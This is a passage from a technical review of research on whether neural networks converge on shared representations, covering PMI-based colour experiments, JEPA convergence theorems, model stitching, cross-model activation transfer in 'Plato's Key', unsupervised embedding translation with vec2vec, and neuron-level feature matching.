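This endpoint is more limited than the phrase "model of reality" suggests, because it covers only pairs of events and ignores their order. For example, lightning before thunder counts the same as thunder before lightning.

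### Colours in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours, where the results can also be compared with human perception. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs and counted how often colours occurred together. They then computed the PMI of each pair of colours, treated high values as short distances, and arranged the colours in three dimensions to fit those distances as closely as possible.

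The text comparison used 20 colour words in short sentences such as "The color red". It measured distances between the sentences' representations in two versions of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. One version had also had contrastive training. The arrangements of colours from pixels and from both text models roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences to people.

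The text result is more surprising than the image result. Nearby pixels often belong to the same surface, so similar colours should occur together in pictures, but there is no equally simple reason for words for similar colours to appear in similar sentences. Huh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger language models matched human colour distances more closely. However, they show the match in plots of a few colours rather than as a score, and colours are a favourable case because each common colour word refers to something visible and fairly definite.

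### Where the proof needs one-to-one observation

In the invented world, observation is no longer one-to-one if pictures distinguish riverbanks from bank branches but the text uses "bank" for both. The word then makes up 20% of observations, and "river, bank" makes up 4.2% of pairs. The pair's PMI is log(0.042/(0.1 × 0.2)) = log 2.1, or about 0.74. The text model has this one value where the image model has two, 1.39 and −1.61. More training cannot remove the difference, because each model already has the correct values for its own data. The proof also fails if one event can produce many observations, as when people describe the same scene in different words.

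The argument also requires the table of PMI values to be a table of inner products. Not every table of numbers can be one, just as not every list of distances fits a real set of points. Huh and colleagues prove that the PMI table qualifies if no two different events occur together more often than chance, the values for different events are nearly equal, and each event recurs often enough near itself. The river and the riverbank violate the first requirement because they occur together more often than chance. The three requirements are sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that others can relax them.

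*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* raises several more objections. Different training sets may have different PMI tables. Real representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, while the table covers billions of items, and nobody has shown that it can be compressed that far. Some contrastive models learn a scaling factor, which changes the optimum. Finally, it is unclear why PMI should describe models that do not learn contrastively, including most language models.

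### A theorem about training pairs

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves a result that depends less on a particular formula. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network that learns to give similar representations to two views of the same thing, such as two photographs of one scene or two crops of one photograph. Giving every input the same representation would satisfy this goal, so training includes a second term that keeps the representations spread out.

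The theorem again starts from an idealised world, with a finite number of states that each modality shows in its own way. Encoders trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation if two conditions hold:

- the training pairs link the same world states, equally often, in every modality;
- the best solution is unique apart from rotation.

The proof replaces every picture and every caption with the number of the state it represents. The training objective depends only on which states form pairs and which representations they receive, so the image problem and the text problem become identical. If that problem has only one solution, both encoders must find it.

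Balestriero and LeCun also identify the solution for one common type of JEPA, which is a spectral embedding. It treats the states as points joined by links, where the strength of a link is the share of training pairs that connect its two states. The first coordinate of the representation gives strongly linked states similar numbers, while keeping the average at 0 and the variance at 1. Each further coordinate does the same but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

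A small example has four equally common scenes: a dog running, a dog digging, a parked bus and a moving bus. In half of all training pairs, both views show the same scene. In 40% they show different scenes with the same subject, and in 10% one shows a dog and the other a bus. The best first coordinate is 1 for both dog scenes and −1 for both bus scenes. A second coordinate could equally well separate the two dog scenes or the two bus scenes. If two encoders have only two dimensions each, one may distinguish the dog scenes and the other the bus scenes, and no rotation will make them match. The solution is unique only if the last direction that fits is better preserved between views than the first one left out. With one dimension, that difference is 0.7 in this example, on a scale where a perfectly preserved direction has the value 1.

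The pairs in real modalities never match exactly. For spectral embeddings, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the typical distance between the two representations of a state, after the best rotation, is at most

(2√2 / δ) · ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where K₁ and K₂ are the tables of links in the two modalities, adjusted for how common each state is, and δ is the gap in one of them. If the tables in the example differ by 0.05, the bound is 0.20, which is small for coordinates with a variance of 1. If the gap were only 0.07, the bound would be 2.0, more than the largest distance possible, so it would guarantee nothing. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound.

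Distinctions with a large gap, which are often the broad ones, therefore survive some mismatch between the pairs, while finer distinctions may not. This would fit the finding that image and text models agree mainly on broad structure, although the theorem does not show that this is the cause.

### Why predicting the next token meets the condition only partly

Real observations also contain information specific to one modality, such as the wording of a caption or the angle of a camera. Two people's captions of a scene share only the scene, but two fragments of one caption also share its wording, so an encoder can make their representations similar by representing the wording. The dimensions it uses for this do not help its representations match those of a vision model, because a photograph does not determine how someone will describe it.

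Next-token prediction resembles the second case. For a context c followed by token y, the loss is

−h(c)·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h(c)·w_v),

where h(c) is the model's representation of the context and w_v is a list of numbers for each token v in the vocabulary. The first term pulls the context toward its actual continuation, and the second prevents it from being close to every token at once. This has the form of a JEPA whose training pairs are the beginning of a text and its continuation. Both parts come from the same document, with the same author and style.

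Contexts also become linked indirectly when the same token follows them. For example, two differently worded descriptions of a seaside scene may both continue with "beach". Linking all the descriptions of one scene this way takes a great deal of text, and frequent words such as "the" also link descriptions of unrelated scenes. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models become similar to vision models mainly through scale. They present this explanation as a heuristic because their theorems do not cover next-token prediction, whose optimum is unique at best up to an invertible linear map.

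*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the similarity among next-token predictors. It uses artificial languages in which each sentence is generated as a tree. An abstract symbol at the top expands into two more specific symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on until there are 16 words. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and vocabularies below, so the trees for a sentence and its translation match only in their upper levels.

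To predict the next word as well as possible, a network must work up the tree from the words to infer the hidden symbols, then back down to the next word. The shared symbols should therefore appear in the middle layers. Small transformers represented translations most similarly in those layers, even when each network had learned only one of the two languages. A network learns only the lower levels of the tree from few training sentences and can learn the higher, shared levels from more, which would explain why similarity rises with data.

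Next-token prediction can thus produce a partly shared representation without training pairs that link two descriptions. The similarity remains imperfect because the network also needs the language-specific symbols to produce the next word. Doshi and colleagues also found that one network can arrange two languages similarly but along different directions. The directions matched only when enough training sentences mixed the two languages, so a direction found in one language may not be reusable in the other.

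### What changing the training pairs does

Balestriero and LeCun tested their account by training text encoders of the same design on the same texts, but with different training pairs. The table shows each encoder's mutual nearest-neighbour score with DINOv2, using ten neighbours among about 1,000 pictures. The score expected by chance is about 0.01.

| Training signal | Trained on Flickr captions, tested on Flickr pictures | Trained on web texts, tested on Wikipedia pictures |
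|---|---|---|
| Pairs of texts about the same image | 0.232 | 0.184 |
| Pairs of altered copies of one text | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.122 | 0.111 |

The encoder that scored 0.184 has 109 million parameters. On the same Wikipedia pictures, the language model Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.151, though both had trained on over 100 times as much text. The encoder also scored higher on a width-corrected version of CKA (0.507 against 0.418 for Qwen) and on a set of 5,000 pictures (0.161 against 0.108). Nobody has yet tested it on the sets of millions in which agreement on individual neighbours almost disappeared.

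A control experiment tested whether the gain came from the training signal or from the information in the texts. When a next-token model received two captions of the same Flickr picture in a row, its score rose only from 0.122 to 0.132. Information about which captions belong together was therefore not enough to produce the gain.

Video allowed a test on both the image and text sides, because a clip has many frames and captions. The score between an image encoder and a text encoder was 0.039 when the training pairs came from single frames and single captions, and 0.067 when they came from different frames and different captions of a clip. DINOv2, trained on crops of single pictures, was more similar to the image encoder trained on crops than to the one trained on different frames. This supports the idea that similarity depends on whether the pairs match as well as on how good they are.

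The comparison with large language models has two weaknesses. First, an image-captioning model with a vision component from CLIP wrote two of the three texts for each web image. The text encoder never received a picture, but its training texts carried information from a system that had learned from images and text together. In a smaller experiment, pairing the original web text with a paraphrase written without the image gave a score of 0.060, compared with 0.107 for the generated captions. Second, one of the four full-scale training runs reached only 0.121, though the average of all four was 0.168. These problems affect the comparison with Qwen much more than the comparisons in the table, where all the encoders in a column used the same texts.

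A follow-up in November, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), addresses the role of the captioning model. They had a language model write a new description of the scene each text suggested, then trained an encoder on pairs of original texts and new descriptions. They used a few hundred image–text pairs to choose the language model's instructions, but did not train any network on those image–text pairs. The representations of a 109-million-parameter encoder trained this way on Wikipedia were more similar to DINOv2's than those of any language model they tested, the largest of which had 284 billion parameters.

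The follow-up also gives a precise form of the limit on similarity that Huh and colleagues proposed. A text encoder can match only the part of a vision model's representation that text can predict. If captions never mention colour, for instance, no text encoder can match the directions the vision model uses for colour.

These experiments show that the training signal can matter more than a several-hundredfold difference in size. In one series, more data helped when the paired texts were about the same image, but it did not make up for poor pairs. Encoders trained on altered copies of single texts scored between 0.054 and 0.057 on the Wikipedia pictures, whether the texts came from 0.4 million images or 51 million. Over the same range, encoders trained on pairs of texts about the same image improved from 0.090 to 0.115.

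On this view, the levelling off among newer language models could be a limit of next-token prediction rather than of what images and text have in common. Huh and colleagues expected some training methods to reach the endpoint more efficiently than others, which fits the finding that next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same score of about 0.11. But in the theory, encoders with mismatched pairs can have different optima, and these would remain different even with unlimited data. The experiments do not show which explanation applies to large language models.

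### A proof for linear networks

The theorem about training pairs concerns an encoder's final representation. Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) covers hidden layers, explaining a proof first published in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). The networks in the proof are stacks of linear layers. One layer can be stretched and the next can undo the stretch, so hidden layers differ across most of the best solutions. Ziyin and Chuang prove that ordinary training nevertheless leads to solutions whose hidden layers match.

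The reason is a side effect of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights in small steps using random batches of examples. To a first approximation, this method minimises not just the loss ℓ but

average ℓ + η · average ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient, which determines each update. Among solutions with the same loss, training prefers the one with the smallest gradients.

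In a two-layer example, networks A and B must output the same two unrelated quantities, which vary equally and have equally noisy labels. Network A receives the quantities as they are, while network B receives the first one multiplied by 100. In both networks, the gradient term is smallest when the two quantities have equal strength in the hidden layer, so the networks' hidden representations match. Under the general theorem, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks have different widths, depths and starting weights and their inputs differ by any invertible linear change.

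Weight decay breaks the match. With that penalty in place of the gradient term, the first quantity in network B is √100 = 10 times as strong as the second, because the solution with the smallest weights depends on the units of the input. A rule that picks out one solution for each network does not necessarily pick the same one for both. Ziyin and Chuang list five other ways to break the match:

- training with infinitely small steps, which preserves traces of the starting weights;
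- transforming the labels differently for each network;
- getting stuck at a solution that is not the best;
- giving each network useful information that the other lacks;
- needing a solution so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training with finite steps cannot settle there.

Several of these are common in practice. The match between all layers also reflects how simple the model is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that the trained network is equivalent to one with a single layer, so the proof does not capture what depth contributes. The proof does show that networks can come to match without many tasks or greater capacity. Ziyin and Chuang also distinguish their mechanism from a preference for simple functions, since all the competing solutions compute the same function.

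### Shared attributes with different strengths

None of the proofs so far explains why real networks agree more on neighbours than on distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation based on the idea that features are directions. It describes the representation of an input X as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Here Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, such as "animal" or "sand", and most of its entries are zero. M gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies M and Z entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η is noise. Only Z is the same for every network, so the networks would be converging on Z.

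A picture of a dog on a beach might share three attributes with a picture of a puppy in the waves, but only one each with pictures of a cat on a sofa and an empty deckchair on the sand. A network that represents "animal" strongly will place the cat closer than the deckchair, and a network that represents "sand" strongly will do the opposite. Both will place the puppy closest, unless a single attribute outweighs all the others. Two networks can therefore have the same close neighbours but different distances and a different ordering of less similar things.

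The researchers tested this with 30 representations from text, image and combined models of up to four billion parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each representation and compared the resulting lists of features. Neighbour scores were usually higher for these features than for the original representations, especially between image and text models. This would be expected if networks share attributes but encode them differently. However, they also removed features active on more than 10% of inputs, which may account for part of the gain.

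Noise could explain why similarity rises with training data. If so, networks should represent rare things less accurately and agree on them less. Among common English words, language models and text-embedding models did agree more on the more frequent ones. The loss of similarity was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, as an ordinary sampling error would be. The trend remained among words of the same grammatical type, and among words that were a single token in every model.

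This account describes the form of a shared representation better than it explains its origin. It assumes the same list of attributes for every network, without showing from the data why networks should learn those attributes rather than others.

### Whether agreement shows that networks represent reality

The mathematical accounts assume a world and then show that networks would share a representation of it. Arguing in the other direction, from a shared representation to the world, is harder. In their follow-up, Balestriero and LeCun define the "world" as whatever the two modalities share. So if captions name the stock-photo site whose watermark appears on a picture, the watermark counts as part of the world.

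*The Concept of Representation in ML* bases a more general objection on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state is active whenever a network receives a picture of a dog, but also when it receives one of a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, making its response to the horse an error, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", making both responses correct. Correlations between inputs and activations fit both descriptions. If a second network had the same pattern of activations, the two networks would be perfectly similar, but this would not settle what either state represents.

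In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that networks share a structure but deny that it must be the fundamental structure of reality. Different models can all place "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", whether in English, Portuguese or pictures, even though dragons don't exist. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how things seem to people. Room-temperature water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to one that has been in cold water.

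An alternative explanation is that people write about and photograph some things together because they experience them together. On this view, texts and pictures have similar patterns because both come from human experience, which the world causes but does not fully determine.

The dragon example is a good objection to the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues also allow a weaker reading. An "event" in their derivation can be any variable that links observations, even one with no physical meaning. Stories and pictures of dragons could then count as events. But on that reading, the shared representation describes only whatever produced the data.

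*The Concept of Representation in ML* proposes looking at what a network uses a state for. Researchers would have to identify the state, find which later parts of the network use it, and show how it contributes to success or failure at a task. If later layers use the supposed dog state to answer whether the animal barks, and the network answers wrongly when a horse activates that state, there is reason to call the activation an error. Researchers could test this by changing the state and observing the answers.

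Determining whether networks converge on the world itself or on human experience of it would take a different kind of evidence. Ramidi and Scharp note that shared structure could come from the methods used to build representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions particular to Earth. Training on data that do not show everyday human surroundings, such as the pictures of cells in the comparison with brains, can rule out some of these possibilities.

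## Whether one network can use another's internal states

Two networks can arrange inputs in similar ways without either being able to compute with the other's representations. Similarity scores only compare the two arrangements, so researchers test whether the representations are usable by passing them from one network to another and checking whether the receiving network produces correct outputs. Language models can use some of each other's representations after only a rotation and a change of scale, though the clearest evidence covers only simple facts. Some popular tests are so lenient that unrelated networks pass them.

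Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, show that representations mapped from one model can closely resemble another's without improving its answers. They fitted a linear map from the representations of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, two small language models from the same family, on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The mapped representations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. Adding them at low strength while the larger model processed a question did not improve its answers, and replacing its own representations with them made the answers worse. A cosine similarity of 0.97 still leaves an error about a quarter as long as the vector, which may be enough to obscure the differences between intermediate answers.

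The standard measures have a related weakness. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two studies in which these measures missed changes that strongly affected a network's accuracy, or reacted to changes that did not affect it.

### Joining networks with a trained layer

In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi proposed judging two representations by how usable one is in place of the other. Their method, model stitching, joins the early layers of a network A (the sender) to the late layers of a network B (the receiver) through a simple connecting layer s, called the stitch:

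stitched(x) = B_late( s( A_early(x) ) ).

Researchers freeze both networks and train only the stitch, using the correct answers for some task. If the stitched network is at least as accurate as B alone, they call the two networks compatible at that layer. The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could solve the task itself. Bansal and colleagues used a layer that applies the same linear map at every position in an image, with a normalisation step before and after it.

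Lenc and Vedaldi found early layers of image networks more interchangeable than later ones, as Koepke and colleagues recount. The 2021 work revived the method to test the Anna Karenina scenario. Part of the method's appeal is that its result depends on which network comes first, whereas CKA gives the same score in either order. If network A's early layers improve network B, this seems to show that A's representation is better and not merely different.

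High similarity puts some limit on how badly a stitch can fail. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper bound on a stitched network's error from kernel alignment, a similarity measure closely related to CKA. But a good stitch could also join two dissimilar representations, so low error after stitching does not show that the representations are similar.

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid the trained stitch. They describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. In the notation of Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, the relative representation of an input z in a network E is

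r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(a_k))],

where a₁ to a_k are the anchors and sim is usually cosine similarity. In the earlier example of dog, wolf and jellyfish, one network placed dog at (3, 1) and the other at (1, −3). With wolf and jellyfish as anchors, dog becomes (0.96, 0.32) in both, because rotation leaves cosines unchanged. If researchers train a network's late layers to read relative representations, those layers can accept input from another network that uses the same anchors, with no further training. However, both networks must process the same anchors, and the method works only as far as their cosines really agree.

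### Why a successful stitch can mislead

A trained stitch may do more than translate one network's representations into another's. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined layers at different depths in small image classifiers and got high accuracy even when they fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another, so that the receiver reprocessed what the sender had already largely processed. They suspected that the stitch was producing a representation that happened to lead to the right outputs but differed from the one the receiver normally gets.

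Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks known to use different information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network can classify these pictures by shape or by colour. They trained one network on digits with random background colours, so that only shape was useful, and another on pictures where only colour was useful. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the combination did better than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

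The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a network on plain coloured squares, with no digits, and stitched it into one trained on grey digits. The digit network scored 99% on its own task. With the stitch, its late layers sorted the coloured squares into ten classes with 100% accuracy.

In a further test without a sender, they chose a random vector for each class, added noise to produce thousands of variants, and fed these through a stitch into ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 97% when the stitch led into the third block of layers and 100% when it led into later points, compared with the classifier's usual 76% on photographs. It was only about 5% for the first block and 4% for the second. They did not tune the training of these stitches, and suggest that longer training might make the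 earlier ones work too.

The most direct evidence that a stitch can perform a computation of its own comes from joining a digit classifier to itself. Smith and colleagues trained the stitch with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 should be classified as an 8. Although both halves represented digits identically, the stitch learned to turn each digit into the next, especially in the later layers.

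They attribute these results to clustering. A good classifier gathers the inputs of each class into a tight cluster, and the stitch only has to send each cluster to where the receiver gives the desired answer. When they spread the noise more widely around each class vector, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. The explanation also fits the earlier point that a linear map can send any set of linearly independent positions to any other. With ten classes and hundreds of dimensions, a linear stitch can easily match the clusters, whatever they represent.

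Smith and colleagues also challenge the idea that stitching can show which representation is better. The shape network performed better with the colour network stitched into it, but at some layers the colour network also performed better with the shape network stitched into it. By this test, each representation would be better than the other. Failed stitches are also ambiguous, because the right map may exist even if training didn't find it.

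*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts the criticism and tries to revise the method. It attributes the problem to invariances, the changes in an input that a network ignores. An ordinary stitch does not detect that the shape network ignores background colour while the colour network ignores shape. The revised test also checks compatibility in the backward direction. It can distinguish networks that rely on different cues, and it substantially reduces false matches based on cues that neither network had learned.

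These results weaken stitching as evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. A more convincing test would fit the map without training it on the desired answers, and would restrict it so tightly that it could perform little of the task itself.

### Plato's Key

In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues came close to such a test, using language models that complete statements of fact. They gave one model, the recipient, the words "The capital of Germany is", which it normally completes with "Berlin". They then took another model's representation at the word "France", rotated and scaled it, and put it in place of the recipient's representation at "Germany". The transfer worked if the recipient then produced "Paris".

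The test builds on earlier findings about how language models recall facts. The early and middle layers form a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use this representation as a key to look up the answer stored in the model's parameters. Cheng and colleagues aimed to transfer only the key for France, so that the recipient model would look up "Paris" with its own later layers.

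The map from a donor representation z_A to a recipient representation ẑ_B is

ẑ_B = μ_B + s·R(z_A − μ_A).

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average keys in the two models. R is the Procrustes rotation from the donor's keys to the recipient's. The number s is the spread of the recipient's keys divided by the spread of the donor's. A single matrix calculation gives R, so nothing has to be trained by trial and error. If Z_A and Z_B hold the centred keys, with one column per fact, the calculation factorises

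Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ,

where Σ contains only scaling factors, and then takes R = UVᵀ. Dropping Σ removes any stretching and leaves a rotation. If the models have different widths, R is the nearest equivalent of a rotation between spaces of different dimension.

The experiment covered 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, in 20 ordered pairs of donor and recipient. The 8,800 facts came from 16 relations, such as countries and their capitals or books and their authors. For each pair, the researchers used only facts that both models could recall, and fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of them. They used separate subjects for fitting the map, choosing layers and running the final test, so a map fitted on France was never tested on France.

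The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of swaps, with a range of 34% to 46% across pairs. Swaps within one model, such as replacing the recipient's representation of "Germany" with its own representation of "France", worked in a median of 55% of cases, so even a perfect translation between models would probably not reach 100%. The best control for each pair, such as a random rotation or one fitted to shuffled facts, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

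More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. The table gives the number of pairs in which each alternative was significantly better or worse.

| Map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (any linear map, with a penalty on large weights) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after equalising the variance in all directions | 2 | 13 | 5 |
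| Small trained network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with the scale that minimises squared error | 0 | 7 | 13 |

The last row shows that a closer geometric match is not always more usable. When the match is imperfect, a map that minimises squared error shrinks every prediction toward the average, because this reduces the error. The recipient then gets a weaker version of "France", and the swap fails more often, even though the map fits better by the usual measure. Rescaling ridge regression removed most of its disadvantage, which also suggests that shrinkage is the cause.

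The rotation preserves every distance up to a common scale, so it cannot rearrange clusters as freely as a stitch can. Its success means that the language models arrange these subjects in roughly the same way, and that the recipient's later layers still work despite the remaining mismatch. Pairs from different families (median 40%) did almost as well as pairs from the same family (median 43%). The highest score, 46%, was for a transfer from GLM-4-9B to Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different developers.

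Cheng and colleagues also chained rotations, taking a key from model A to model B and then to model C. The chain kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of a direct rotation from A to C. If each pair of models had shared a different part of its structure, the chain should have lost more accuracy. The result suggests that all three share largely the same part.

That part is also smaller than the full representation. When the researchers kept only the 256 directions in which each model's keys varied most, out of the thousands a layer typically has, the rotation retained a median of 74% of its accuracy, so the remaining directions still contribute.

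A last experiment tested facts that a recipient model stores but fails to recall, which Cheng and colleagues call dark memories. A rotated key from another model recovered 18% of them, while controls recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). On this account, a model can fail to recall a fact because it forms a poor key, even though its parameters contain the answer.

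### How far the result extends

Plato's Key is better evidence of interchangeability than a stitch, but it covers only factual recall. The main test used facts that both models could already recall, so the donor's key selected an answer the recipient could already produce and did not give it a new ability or line of reasoning. The rotation was also fitted at the last token of a subject, so it might not work for grammar, plans or intermediate steps in a calculation.

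The researchers chose the donor and recipient layers that gave the highest transfer accuracy on the validation facts. This does not inflate the 41%, because they reported results on separate test facts. But the figure describes the best pair of layers and is little evidence about the others. Choosing layers by accuracy also does not guarantee that the donor's representation contained only a key. A representation from a layer where look-up has already begun could contain part of the answer.

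The experiment also does not show that convergence increases with model size. The three pairs that included the 27-billion-parameter model scored 35%, 39% and 45%, and the three that included the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38%, 39% and 43%. No effect of size is visible, though twenty pairs are too few to rule one out. All 12 models also learned from text, probably with much web material in common, so the result cannot show whether their representations are similar because they reflect the same reality or because the models were trained on the same data. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, nevertheless concluded that interpretability is "probably solvable", but solving it would require much more than moving single facts between models.

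Other attempts to move representations between language models have had mixed results. According to *LatentPort* (2026), *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* found that similarity scores did not consistently predict whether a transferred representation would change the recipient's behaviour, and that the effects depended on the pair of models. Zhang and Xin's failed attempt involved multi-step reasoning and used models smaller than any in Plato's Key. The two experiments differ in task, model size and method, so they do not show which difference matters.

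A network can use more of another's internal states when the connection between them is trained. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes a method that passes representations from the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version. The pair outperforms the smaller model alone on tasks that need long answers, such as mathematics and programming, and scored 88% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The method is useful, but it is weaker evidence about what the models share, because they belong to the same family and the trained connection may itself produce some of the improvement.

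### Translating embeddings without matched examples

All the methods so far need matched examples, meaning inputs that both networks have processed. If two networks arrange their representations of the world in the same way, it should be possible to find a translation between them without matched examples, just as someone could line up two copies of an unlabelled map by their coastlines.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one network to another without matched pairs. An embedding model turns a whole text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems store these lists in databases. Jha and colleagues' Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained with the same objective on the same modality, but with different data and designs, share enough structure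 for a translation to be learned without such pairs.

Their method, vec2vec, translates an embedding u from the first model into the second model's space as

F(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))).

A₁ is a small network that brings the first model's embeddings into a shared space, T is a network that all translations have in common, and B₂ leads out into the second model's space. Training uses a million texts for each model, with no text in both sets, and has four goals:

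- a discriminator, a network trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from genuine embeddings, and should also be unable to tell the two models' embeddings apart in the shared space;
- an embedding sent into the shared space and back to its own model should be unchanged;
- an embedding translated to the other model and back should also be unchanged;
- the inner products between texts should stay the same after translation.

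The first goal alone would not be enough, because a translator could produce a perfectly convincing set of embeddings while giving every text the embedding of some other text. The last goal prevents most such mix-ups by preserving how close texts are to one another. For one pair of models, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly. Removing any one of the inner-product goal, the there-and-back goal or the discriminator in the shared space reduced this to 0%.

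Jha and colleagues tested the method by translating embeddings of questions and Wikipedia passages and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings belonged to the same text. Across 20 ordered pairs of models, the nearest embedding was the correct one in 82% to 100% of cases. Six pairs were easy because their models all derive from BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14 pairs, untranslated embeddings matched about 0% of the time, so the method found a correspondence that comparing the embeddings directly did not reveal.

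Jha and colleagues also fed translated embeddings of 50 company emails to an existing tool that reconstructs text from embeddings. For some pairs of models, a language model classified the reconstructions as revealing information about 80% of the emails. Someone who stole a database of embeddings could therefore learn about the original text without access to the model that produced the embeddings.

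The method fails in several situations. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, the 14 harder pairs matched only 1% to 60% of texts. For one of these pairs, cosine similarity only fell from 0.83 on the original kind of text to 0.82 on medical records, but correct matches fell from 84% to 1%, so average closeness was again a poor guide to whether the translation was good enough to use. Matching also fell to 1% with only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, although 50,000 were enough for 81%. Training was also unreliable. For models of unrelated design, only three of 15 runs from different random starts reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed.

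Dar replaced most of this method with a much simpler procedure. It groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and pairs clusters across models by comparing the similarities between clusters within each model. The paired cluster centres serve as anchors for relative representations, which supply rough matches between individual texts. The procedure computes a Procrustes rotation from these matches, then repeatedly translates the embeddings, matches them again and updates the map.

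With the same five models, Dar's method matched 96% to 100% of texts. It used 60,000 texts instead of two million and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar's map is also close to a pure rotation, which preserves distances, so the five models must arrange these texts in nearly the same way. This is stronger evidence of convergence than a match made by a flexible translator like vec2vec, which could in principle bend one space into the shape of another.

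Dar tested only one collection of texts, however, and both models' samples came from it. The procedure relies on the same themes forming clusters in both databases, so it might fail if the two covered different subjects. Finding the right text among 8,192 is also easier than among millions, where many candidates would differ only in detail.

The evidence is thinner when one model has learned from images. When Jha and colleagues translated between the five text models and the text side of CLIP, the share of correct matches ranged from 0% to 72%. They also translated captions from a text-only model into CLIP's space and searched 5,000 pictures. The right picture was among the first 16 in 23% of cases, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings. The 23% is far above the roughly 0.3% expected by chance, but CLIP had already been trained to match text with pictures. Koepke and colleagues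 object that studies of unpaired matching between images and text use restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 classes, and that the results do not scale to real-world data.

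## Whether networks share individual features

A rotation can map one language model's representation of "France" into another model's representation space without identifying any feature the models share. Feature labels and detectors apply to individual features, so researchers have looked for shared ones, first among single neurons and later among the directions that sparse autoencoders extract. They have found many matches, but also many neurons and directions without a counterpart. Some of these mismatches come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

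### How two spaces can match when their neurons do not

Suppose a layer of network A has two neurons, one that responds to animals and one that responds to water. Network B represents the same inputs in the same arrangement, rotated by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2.

| Input | A, neuron 1 (animal) | A, neuron 2 (water) | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
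| boat | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| duck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between any two items is the same in both networks. For example, cat and duck are 1 apart, and cat and boat are 1.41 apart. CKA, RSA and Procrustes would therefore all give a perfect score. But neither neuron in B stands for animals or for water. The first is positive for the cat, negative for the boat and zero for the duck, and the second is active for everything except the hammer. A's animal neuron has a correlation of 0.71 with both, so neither is a better match. In larger layers, the new neurons barely resemble the old ones. If 4,000 neurons vary equally and independently, a random rotation leaves a typical correlation of about 0.016 (1/√4000) between an old neuron and a new one.

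B still represents animals, because (b₁ + b₂)/√2 is 1 for the cat and the duck and 0 for the boat and the hammer. The feature is a direction in B that doesn't align with any single neuron. Two networks can therefore share all their features even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

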